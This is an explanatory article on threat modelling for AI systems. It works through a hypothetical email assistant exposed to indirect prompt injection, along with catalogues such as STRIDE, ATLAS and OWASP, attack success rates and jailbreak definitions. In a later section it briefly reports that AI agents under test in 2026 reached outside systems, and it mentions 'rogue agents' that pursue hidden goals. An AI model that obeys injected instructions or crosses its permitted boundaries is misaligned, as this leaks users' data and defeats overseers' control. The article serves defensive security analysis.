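# Threat modelling for AI systems: what it leaves out and how to measure the risk that remains

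## What a threat model is and what changes when the system is learned

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect in a system, who might attack it, what those attackers want, know and can reach, and which safeguards protect against them. Security engineers write one while designing or reviewing a system to decide where to focus their effort. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something such as a piece of data, an application or a whole environment.

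Threat modelling developed around software that people write line by line. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes such software as having known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs, and fairly stable ways of failing. Many of those assumptions don't hold for AI systems, especially systems that generate text or take actions. AI systems are learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Examples include spam filters, image classifiers, and chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text).

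### An email assistant and its threat model

Suppose a hypothetical company with 200 employees receives 5,000 messages a day from outside and gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant is a large language model that can read the company's incoming mail, search its files and send messages. When an employee types "answer the supplier's question about delivery dates", the assistant finds the message, looks up the dates and writes back. The harm to prevent is the assistant sending a confidential file to an outsider because an incoming message contained an instruction to do so.

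The danger is real. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on learned systems, describes nearly the same case, in which an attacker's text causes a model built into an email client to forward certain emails to an inbox the attacker controls.

A threat model for the assistant starts with assets, the things worth protecting. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a NIST draft, builds the whole exercise around selected data, which suits the company well because its assets are its contracts, salary lists and unreleased designs. Microsoft's guidance adds less traditional assets, such as users' trust and the correctness of responses. An assistant that gets delivery dates wrong damages both, even if it leaks nothing.

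The threat model also describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and access. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals by whether the attacker is trying to break the system's availability, its integrity (so that it does what the attacker wants instead of what its user wants), the privacy of its data, or the owner's restrictions on its use. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing about its inner workings. An attacker's access may let them control some of the training data, query the model, change the documents and web pages it will read, or alter the model itself.

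The outsider in the example wants one file, has never seen the weights and cannot log in to the assistant, but can still put text in front of the model by sending an email. A company that wants to hear from new customers can hardly take this access away.

The path of attack is the sequence of steps from attacker to asset. Here the outsider writes a message, and the mail server accepts it. An employee then asks the assistant to go through the inbox. The assistant treats the text of the message as an instruction, finds the file and sends it. Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack.

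Drawing the path an attack would take can change how serious a threat seems. A Microsoft catalogue of failures included a case in which someone adds noise to an X-ray image and changes the reading from "normal" to "abnormal", supposedly without special privileges. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) sketched how such a clinic's system might look and objected that the attacker would still need permission to write the altered image back into the clinic's store. The same exercise makes the threat to the email assistant look more serious, because anyone can send it an email.

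The last part of the threat model is the safeguards, each of which applies at a particular step of the path. The company might filter incoming mail, choose a model whose developers trained it to disregard instructions found in mail, or have a second model inspect outgoing mail. It might also use an ordinary program to hold every confidential attachment until an employee approves it. That program works the same way whatever the incoming message contains, though the employee may still be fooled. Vassilev and colleagues judge that current defences against messages containing malicious instructions do not give full protection. They note that designers may therefore assume some attacks will succeed and limit what the model can do in those cases.

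### Written rules and learned behaviour

Suppose the company used an ordinary mail program with a written rule that files marked confidential may go only to addresses inside the company. The rule is part of a specification, a separate description of what the program must do. If a marked file goes to an outside address, the program is clearly faulty, and a programmer can look for the line of code that let the file through. She can also reason about messages that nobody has sent yet, because the code compares an address with a list and ignores the rest of the message.

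Real specifications have gaps, and ordinary software fails all the time. Still, there is a text to hold the program against.

No line of code determines whether the assistant acts on an instruction in an email or ignores it. The developers trained the model on many examples until its outputs resembled the ones they wanted, and then they tested it. The company can add a sentence about confidential files to the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application's designer places ahead of the other text the model reads). That sentence is another input that changes what the model tends to do, but nobody can work out from it how the model will respond to a message unlike the ones in the tests.

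Copying the mail program's rule into the assistant would not solve the problem either, because employees do send confidential contracts to outside lawyers and the assistant is supposed to help them. The same outgoing message is correct if an employee requested it and a serious breach if the instruction came from an incoming email. The requirement therefore depends on where the instruction came from, but the model receives both employee requests and incoming emails as text.

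Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the state of research into attacks on language models, that a language model has no single well-defined task to secure and that terms such as "harmful output" have no formal definition. An image classifier, by contrast, has one job, and its accuracy on a set of images measures how well it does that job, with or without an attacker. The paper treats prompt injection, the kind of attack that threatens the email assistant, as easier to assess because the attacker's goal is often clear, such as getting an email sent, and a tester can check directly whether it happened.

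### Adversarial inputs and the search for them

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a learned system fail. For example, someone can slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a cat so that an image classifier labels it "guacamole".

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a bookshop's chatbot is meant to keep the endings of detective novels secret, but a customer gets it to reveal one by asking for a bedtime story with the same plot.

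In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model acts against its user's intent. For example, a recipe page might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI to end its response with a rhyme about cheese. A user who asks for a summary of the page then gets the rhyme as well.

Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a more trusted party's prompt, and they call the recipe-page kind "indirect". The threat to the email assistant is the indirect kind. Indirect injection works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so whoever supplies the data can try to supply instructions too. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is often the victim of an indirect injection.

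Attackers can find such inputs through adversarial optimisation, which means repeatedly revising an input based on how the system responds. With the cat photograph, a program changes a few pixels, keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in "cat" falls, and undoes it otherwise. After enough rounds, the label changes. An attacker who has the weights can do this faster by calculating which way to change each pixel instead of guessing.

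Text is harder to adjust because an attacker cannot change a word by a hundredth, but the same loop still works. In one automated version that Vassilev and colleagues describe, one model writes the attempts, a second is the target, and a third judges whether each attempt succeeded. They also report that some attacks found on models with public weights work on closed models. An outsider could therefore do much of the searching on another model, and the first message to reach the company's mail server might be the finished attack.

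For the same reason, a good record on ordinary mail is weak evidence that the assistant will withstand attacks. It could handle 5,000 messages a day for a year without losing a file, and then lose one to a message that an attacker spent an afternoon refining.

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Threat, vulnerability and risk are close to synonyms in conversation, but security work distinguishes between them. Most of the definitions in NIST's *threat* entry describe a circumstance or event with the potential to do harm. For the company, the threat is that an outsider tries to get a file by writing to an address the assistant reads. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces NIST's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that the source of a threat could exploit. The assistant's vulnerability is that it sometimes acts on instructions in mail it should only read.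 Risk is a quantity, which NIST's *risk* entry describes as typically a function of how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are.

The threat, the vulnerability and the harm from a leak can each change without the others changing. If a rival starts bidding for the same contracts, the threat grows but the assistant is no more vulnerable than before. If the model's developer retrains it to disregard more of the instructions it finds in mail, the vulnerability shrinks, whatever the rival does. If the company publishes the design in the file, outsiders may keep trying and the assistant may keep obeying them, but leaking the file no longer does any harm.

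Official usage is less consistent than this. One of the NIST documents behind the glossary defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is only one of the two components of risk in the others. The phrase "a function of" also doesn't specify the function. For the assistant, a workable definition of risk is how often the company should expect to lose a file and how much each loss would cost, with the uncertainty stated for both figures.

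### A ticked box and a measured rate

A checklist for the assistant might contain the line "Protection against prompt injection: yes". If the company has installed a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions, that answer is correct. But it shows only that the filter exists and is switched on, and it would be the same whether the filter stopped half of all attacks or nearly all of them.

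Review questions can elicit more than a yes or no if they fit the system. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance for Microsoft's own security reviews, includes questions about whether a team has defined a well-formed input for its model and what it does with inputs that don't fit. A team whose model reads X-rays of a fixed size and format can give a useful answer. The email assistant's team can only answer that any email is well-formed, which includes hostile ones.

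Suppose testers write 500 attack messages and send them to the assistant with the filter on. The file goes out in 10 cases. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts judged successful, is 10/500, or 2%. With the filter off, the same messages get the file out 100 times, an ASR of 20%. Against these messages, the filter cuts successes to a tenth, which the company could not have learned from the tick.

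The 2% applies only to these testers and this version of the assistant, and it would probably be higher if the testers had been free to rewrite failed messages and try again. It is also a share of attack messages, and the company does not know how many of the 5,000 messages it receives each day are attacks, so it cannot yet convert the 2% into a number of lost files. The figure is also statistically uncertain because it is based on 10 successes in 500 attempts.

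A checkbox suits some safeguards. A tick can record whether the program that holds confidential attachments for approval is in place, but how often employees approve a message they should have stopped has to be recorded as a rate.

### Three ways a threat model can be incomplete

The company's threat model can omit an attacker or a goal. The company planned for an outsider who wants a file, but it may have overlooked an employee who already has an account and is curious about salaries, or a thief who writes from a real supplier's mailbox. It may also have overlooked other goals an outsider could have. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that causes a mail-reading model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the message spreads like a worm. The company can add such a case once somebody thinks of it, but it is harder to know when the list is complete.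 The Shostack + Friends post listed how to scope the analysis among the questions still unanswered in 2020, and Microsoft concedes that nobody can anticipate every misuse.

A threat model can also omit inputs. Here the document includes the outsider and the file, but not the particular message that works. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10,000<sup>100</sup> forms, which is a 1 followed by 400 zeros. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the readable ones are still far too many to test, and the testers tried 500. The ordinary mail program can receive just as many messages, but this hardly matters because its rule depends only on the address. Researchers who study image classifiers usually limit how far an attacker may alter a picture. Rando and colleagues find no comparably meaningful limit for language models, because any input might set off the forbidden behaviour.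 Adding "unusual wording" to the threat model would acknowledge the gap but would not identify the messages that work.

Finally, the system and its attackers can change after someone has written the threat model. The company may let the assistant open web links, which gives outsiders a new place to leave text for it. The model's developer may also replace the model. Rando and colleagues point out that developers update many influential models without announcing it, so the company may not know that the assistant it tested in March runs on a different model in June. Attackers also learn new techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe evaluations as measurements at a particular moment, which new attacks, more data or improved capabilities can overturn, and they suggest evaluating continuously after deployment. Microsoft's guidance likewise treats threat modelling for AI as ongoing engineering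 work rather than a one-time checklist. For the email assistant, someone has to run the 500 messages again after each update and write some new ones.

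## Listing threats from catalogues and choosing which attackers to plan for

A company can list the threats to its email assistant with the help of catalogues published by security organisations. These range from six broad categories to well over a hundred specific techniques, and an analyst can check whether each entry applies. Some catalogues sort threats by the part of the system at risk, and others by what an attacker does at each stage. An analyst who uses only one catalogue will tend to notice the threats that its way of sorting emphasises.

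### What the main catalogues contain

STRIDE is a list of six threats that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft. The name comes from the threats' initials: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data), repudiation (removing the record of an action to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Each threat violates one property of a secure system. For example, tampering violates integrity and denial of service violates availability. To use STRIDE, an analyst states which properties the system should have, draws its parts and their connections, and checks each important part for the six threats.

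In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani kept the six threats but rewrote the properties for machine learning and listed the ways each kind of data can fail. For example, developers use validation data to decide when a model has trained long enough, and changing a single item in that data may raise the measured error and end training too early. An analyst who had worked only on ordinary databases would probably not think of that.

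Marshall and colleagues' 2019 guidance for Microsoft's security reviews includes a numbered list of attacks. Each entry has a description, some defences, the nearest equivalent in ordinary security and usually a severity rank. For example, an attack is ranked "critical" if it lets the attacker choose which class a model assigns to an input, but "important" if it can only cause a random wrong answer. Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the data a model learns from, the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time.

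A 2020 analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, lists 78 specific risks across nine components of a generic machine-learning system, plus ten risks to the system as a whole. The institute later listed 81 risks for large language models. Such long lists can be hard to use. A *Threat Model Thursday* review of the 2020 analysis on the Shostack + Friends Blog found it unclear which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". Some entries describe what an attacker could do, and others describe the effects of something going wrong. The reviewer thought the 78 risks were more like a library than a checklist or a prompt.

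NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.) classifies attacks mainly by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. The company's threat model already uses those headings.

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage of the attack, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

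The size of ATLAS depends on the version and on how its entries are counted. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 version. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI threats insurance covers, gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for the version two months later. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the security training company EC-Council, cites MITRE's site for 178 techniques and 68 case studies, and the 178 probably includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. A statement such as "we have checked the assistant against ATLAS" therefore means little without a version number.

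Since September 2025, MITRE has given each ATLAS technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. An analyst can use the levels to decide what to look at first, but they don't measure how often a technique succeeds.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guides to software security, ranks its entries. OWASP (2026) released the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August 2026, drawing on thousands of incidents and the work of hundreds of experts. Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which covers models with more power to act than their task requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning fifth.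 The list covers only applications built on language models, so its order doesn't show that Marshall and colleagues were wrong about poisoning. But if the company had taken its priorities from the 2019 guidance, it would have started by protecting training data, which it doesn't have because it bought the model.

The order doesn't simply follow incident counts either. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that prompt injection kept first place despite low incident counts, which OWASP attributes to a "defense effect", meaning that defences are keeping the numbers down. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if victims rarely noticed that an AI system had acted on somebody else's instructions.

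The categories themselves change slowly. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition has the same ten categories as the previous one, with eight reordered and one renamed. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, AI systems that plan and take actions with little supervision. OWASP (2025) illustrates the first entry on that list, "agent goal hijack", with incidents where hidden prompts made workplace assistants leak data, which is almost exactly what the company fears.

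### Running the email assistant through STRIDE and ATLAS

An analyst who applies STRIDE to the whole assistant might write down something like this:

| Threat | Property it violates | What could happen with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone writes to the company while posing as a supplier |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a delivery date in a file that the assistant searches |
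| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can establish whether an employee or an incoming message caused the assistant to send a file |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A confidential file reaches an outsider |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of very long messages slow the assistant to a crawl |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An outsider who can only send mail gets the use of the assistant's right to search files |

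This is a decent start. The repudiation row is new to the company's threat model, and it matters because a file the assistant sends on an attacker's instruction will look in the logs like one an employee wanted to send.

The leak falls under two STRIDE categories, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. But nothing in STRIDE explains how an outsider could obtain the assistant's rights just by writing to it. On an ordinary system, the analyst would check the permissions, and here they are all in order. Anyone may send the company mail, and the assistant may read that mail, search files and send messages. An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection could mark both categories as dealt with.

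The version for machine learning doesn't close this gap. Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality to mean that using a model exposes nothing but its input and output, which protects its training data. A leaked contract is consistent with this definition, because the contract was part of the assistant's input and is now part of its output. Their definition of authorisation is too strict for the assistant. It allows only authorised parties to present inputs to the model, so every email from a stranger would violate it.

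ATLAS fits the assistant better because MITRE has added techniques for agents, and the September 2025 update covers most of the outsider's path. An instruction hidden in an email falls under "LLM Prompt Injection", so the analyst who had never heard of prompt injection would find it in ATLAS. If the instruction has no effect until an employee asks about the inbox, it belongs to the sub-technique "Triggered". Fetching the file comes under "Data from AI Services", and using one of the assistant's tools to send it out comes under "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation".

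The same update includes "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory". If the assistant keeps notes from one day to the next, an instruction in one email could end up in the notes and affect how it handles later emails. The company had not thought of this threat, and would need to know whether the assistant keeps such notes and for how long.

ATLAS also helps decide where to put safeguards. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of MITRE, investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous oversight. It mapped the behaviour it saw to ATLAS, diagrammed the flow of the attacks and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the company's case, the outsider's attack has to end with an outgoing message, however it began, which is a good reason to use the program that holds confidential attachments until an employee approves them.

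ATLAS leaves out failures that involve no attacker. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to Anna, meaning the company's lawyer, and the assistant sends it to another Anna at a rival firm. The contract has leaked just as it would in an attack, but ATLAS has no entry for this because it catalogues attackers' techniques. An analyst using OWASP's list would at least see from its misinformation entry that the assistant can be wrong without an attacker.

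*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) attributes this sort of gap to a difference between security and safety. Security work protects a system from potential attackers, while safety work protects people and property from the system, including when it does what its designers intended. Khlaaf concludes that safety assessments are better suited to assessing harms and can include threat models. The company could apply this by starting from the harm "a confidential file reaches an outsider" and listing every way it could happen, with or without an attacker.

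Like the company's own threat model, neither catalogue contains the actual messages that work.

### What users overlook and what the lists lack

People can overlook threats even when they work from a list. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE. The students listed relatively few wrong threats but overlooked many real ones. Experienced analysts may do better, and the students weren't analysing a learned system. Still, the neatness of the six-row table above is not evidence that it is nearly complete.

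Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, audited three governance frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection toolkit of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a European Commission assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers independently read each document line by line and recorded any recommendation that could compromise security if followed as written. The team discarded points it could not agree on, which left 136 concerns, and four industry experts validated the findings.

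The team calculated that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the ICO toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. These are percentages of the problems the auditors found. Nobody knows how many threats to AI systems exist, so the audit can't establish what share of them a framework covers.

The auditors agreed with each other. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.84 to 0.90. This is good evidence that people working from the same definition flag the same passages, but much weaker evidence that they found everything, because five people can all miss the same thing. Madhavan and colleagues also acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were meant to safeguard rights or promote trustworthy AI. They mainly criticise organisations that treat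 such documents as security guides.

The team's list of root causes may be more useful to the company than its percentages. One cause is a process that lacks necessary instructions, and another is a specification too vague to follow. The company's checklist line "Protection against prompt injection: yes" has both faults, because nobody could tell from it which messages the filter scans or what an employee should do when the filter finds something.

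*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) tries to measure coverage more directly. It compiles 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together, and scores 16 frameworks against each one on a three-point scale. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any of its nine categories, which is hard to reconcile with the 65.3%.

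The percentage calculation might explain this. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, an average of 1.96 becomes 65.3%, but a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. The average of 1.231 for threats from unpredictable agent behaviour would then mean almost no coverage.

Another limitation is that the scores measure how well the frameworks match one particular list of 193 threats. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidates from a long technical description of such systems, and one certified professional carried out the first expert review. Another team with another model could well have ended up with a different list.

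Some of the entries are still worth using. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve too many actions stop reading them, and approval screens whose simple descriptions hide what an action does. Both could defeat the company's last safeguard. An employee might see "Reply to supplier" for the fortieth time that day and approve it without opening the attachment.

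Khlaaf argues, more fundamentally, that AI researchers have borrowed methods from other fields without the assumptions that make them work. For example, some hardware safety methods rely on measured failure rates, which makes sense for components that fail at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur under the same conditions. The assistant is more like software in this respect. A hidden instruction that gets past it once has a good chance of working again, and the attacker can choose when to send it.

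Khlaaf calls the scores from borrowed rating schemes subjective, and Mauri and Damiani report that subjectivity can make the results of DREAD, a scheme designed to accompany STRIDE, inconsistent. Khlaaf also objects to lists of all possible harms because they don't capture how a harm applies to a specific system or how likely it is there.

Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate and assessing the risks within them, as engineers do for self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For the email assistant, the conditions might include which mailboxes it reads, in which languages, and to whom it may write. If the company tested it only on English mail, an office that receives mail in Portuguese is outside those conditions. Khlaaf's position paper includes no experiment showing that analysts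 find more threats this way, but the company could at least use a description of the conditions to notice when its old list no longer applies.

### Choosing which attackers to plan for

After going through a few catalogues, the company will have more threats than it can defend against. It has to decide which attackers to plan for and how much access to assume they have.

Academic research on attacks can mislead a company about which attackers to plan for. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and compared the six most studied attacks on AI with how companies use it. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often gave the attacker too much access and assumed information that real attackers seldom have. For instance, the outsider who wants the company's contract doesn't have the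 model's weights. The company can put attackers who do have them further down the list, but it can't ignore research on them, because some attacks found on public models also work on closed ones.

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from evidence about actual attacks. Gradients are calculations that show someone with the model's weights how to change an input. According to the paper, real attackers mostly use simpler tactics. An attacker might, for example, send the same plainly worded instruction to thousands of companies and see which assistants obey it.

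The email assistant is a good target for that sort of attacker. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which together make a system exploitable through prompt injection. The assistant has all three, and it would be much less useful if it lost any one of them. An outsider who has only the company's email address therefore belongs at the top of the list.

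A model that withstands elaborate attacks may cost more and may do ordinary work less well. If such attacks are unlikely, or could take only something of little value, a company may be better off with a cheaper model and a few safeguards around it, such as holding confidential attachments for approval. A company that holds medical records might reasonably decide that it needs both the safeguards and the more expensive model.

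Past attacks are an imperfect guide to future ones, though. People can only record the attacks they notice, and crude attacks are probably easier to notice. Difficult attacks can also become easy, because once somebody has turned an adversarial optimisation method into a program, other people can run it without understanding it. An ATLAS technique listed as "feasible" in one monthly release could be "realized" in the next, so the company should reconsider the attackers it has dismissed.

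Sometimes the list omits an actor. In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside their tests. The test plans had omitted the agent itself as an actor. They had also omitted the boundary between the test environment and other organisations' systems, relying on it without planning for an agent to cross it.

Those cases don't contradict the finding that human attackers prefer simple tactics, but they show that an accurate study of past attackers can still omit a type of attacker. OWASP's December 2025 list for agents has an entry that comes close to covering them, "rogue agents". Auth0, a company that sells login software, summarises it as compromised agents that go beyond their intended scope and act harmfully or pursue hidden goals. An analyst who took "compromised" literally might still leave out an agent that nobody had tampered with and that went too far while carrying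 out the task its developers had set.

The company's tests also need to be isolated from its real systems. If the test copy of the assistant can reach real contracts and the real mail server, a successful test attack could leak those contracts. The testers should use invented files and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test.

A reasonable plan for the company would cover an outsider who sends the same message to many companies, a rival who writes one for this company, and an employee curious about salaries. It would also cover the assistant overstepping its instructions with no attacker involved. If the company leaves out a thief who has stolen the model's weights, it should write down the omission and the reason, so that a later reviewer can challenge the decision.

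### What a catalogue is good for

A catalogue is most useful for recalling threats that other people have already found. The company had not thought of instructions that persist in the assistant's notes, but an analyst could find that threat in ATLAS in an afternoon. Reading ATLAS would not help the analyst find threats that nobody has reported yet.

A catalogue also gives people common names for threats. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Suppose the company tells the developer of its model that "the assistant did something odd with an email". The developer may think of a wrong answer, a spam problem or an attack. The name "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" is clumsy, but both sides can look it up. OWASP also maps its entries to other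 catalogues, including ATLAS, so testers working from different lists can compare notes.

The third use is keeping a record of what the company has and hasn't examined. MITRE offers a web tool for annotating the ATLAS matrix, but a spreadsheet would also do. Next to prompt injection, the company could enter the date, the version of the assistant and the attack success rate it measured. It would have to write "not tested" next to the poisoning of an agent's memory. Cunningham and Dotter describe scenarios and supporting code for imitating known attacks, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, which could give the company some help in filling such gaps. The record should also include the version of ATLAS, because a technique may be blank only because MITRE added it recently.

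## Defining which inputs an attacker may use

The ATLAS entry "LLM Prompt Injection" covers any message that carries instructions for a model, from one plain sentence to a page of gibberish. Anyone testing the email assistant against such messages first has to decide which ones the attacker may send. Researchers who attack image classifiers have a standard answer to the equivalent question, but it does not apply to text.

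### The standard limit for images

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Under the classic limit, the attacker starts with an ordinary picture and may raise or lower each number by at most 8, which is about 3% of the range. Researchers usually divide the numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why they write the limit as 8/255.

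In symbols, x is the original picture as a list of numbers, δ is the list of changes, and the attacker submits x + δ. A norm is a rule that turns the whole list of changes into one size. The norm used here is the largest single change, ignoring its sign:

‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> = max(|δ<sub>1</sub>|, |δ<sub>2</sub>|, …, |δ<sub>n</sub>|) ≤ 8/255

Other norms measure the size of a change differently. If an attacker changes three numbers by 8, −3 and 0 (on the 0 to 255 scale), the largest change is 8. The straight-line distance, written ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub>, is √(8² + 3² + 0²), or about 8.5.

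Once the limit is fixed, a tester can search for the worst permitted change to each picture in a collection and report the share that the classifier still labels correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The best classifiers label nearly 100% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Under attack, the team's best classifier labelled 74% correctly, a record at the time, after training on 300 million synthetic images. The team estimated that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% with more training of the same kind, and that matching human performance would take roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

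### Necessary but not sufficient

Rando and colleagues describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is necessary because an attacker who can make large changes can nearly always make small ones too, but it is not sufficient because many other changes fall outside the limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but the change is large in any of the usual norms because each pixel takes its neighbour's value. A classifier could pass the 8/255 test and still fail on the shifted picture.

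A classifier arguably should not score 100% on attacked photographs, because some permitted changes alter what the picture shows, and a new label is then correct. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered photographs that had fooled their best classifier, and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked photographs for this reason. One photograph labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people.

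Few real attackers are also bound by the limit. The usual example is someone subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks signs down.

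### Five kinds of limit

Gilmer and colleagues therefore started from real products and considered what an attacker would be free to do. They arrived at five kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | No convincing real case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright detector |
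| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | An advert contains a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or still performs a certain function | A spammer rewrites an advertisement until it passes the filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

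The first row matches the norm limit most closely, but it is the only one without a real example. Pirates don't need to make invisible changes to a video, because viewers who want a free boxing match will accept a cropped picture. Still, Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that assumed small changes to a given input.

The right row for the email assistant depends on who else reads the mail. If an employee reads each message before the assistant does, the third row applies, because the attacker's message has to look innocent. If the assistant goes through the inbox alone, the last row applies, and the attacker can send pages of nonsense. The spammer's row fits less well because spam has to make sense to the person it is meant to persuade, while a hidden instruction only has to work on the model.

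The company can change which row applies. White text on a white background lets an attacker satisfy the human reader and the model with different parts of the same message. If the company strips out the formatting and shows employees exactly the text that the model receives, the attacker has to find one text that works on both. The system then enforces the limit, whereas attackers could ignore a limit that was only assumed in the threat model.

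Testers can also check their work by comparing results under different limits. An attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less, so attacks should succeed at least as often when the limits are looser. When published results show the opposite, Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. If the company's testers got the file out less often when they could write anything than when they had to write plausible business letters, they probably hadn't searched well enough for attacks.

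### Why language models have no original to measure from

A norm measures the distance between an attacked input and an original. Attacks on image classifiers need an original for comparison because the right label depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, the label "dog" is correct. That label is an error only if the picture still shows a cat, and keeping the picture close to the original is a rough way to ensure that it does.

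Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no limit on how far an input may be from a starting text. If a developer never wants a model to explain how to build a bomb, the explanation is a failure whatever the user typed, so the attacker has no reason to start from a particular text and stay near it. A role-play, a long conversation and a string of gibberish are all legitimate attacks, and no distance measure relates them.

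Whether the email assistant fails by sending a confidential file depends on who asked for it, not on how the message compares with an original. An outsider could write a whole email, so a test that only lets the attacker add one sentence to a real supplier's email would miss attacks open to that outsider. Rando and colleagues therefore also treat prompt injection as unbounded, and note that an attacker may work over several exchanges or place text in several sources that the model reads.

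Without a limit on inputs, it is also unclear what should count as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model produces forbidden output, but the user learns nothing. A customer could likewise type out the ending of a detective novel and get the bookshop's chatbot to repeat it. A tester who counted that as a jailbreak would report a high success rate without finding anything useful. A tester of the email assistant would make the same mistake by logging in as an employee who is allowed to share a contract, asking the assistant to send it to a lawyer, and recording a leak.

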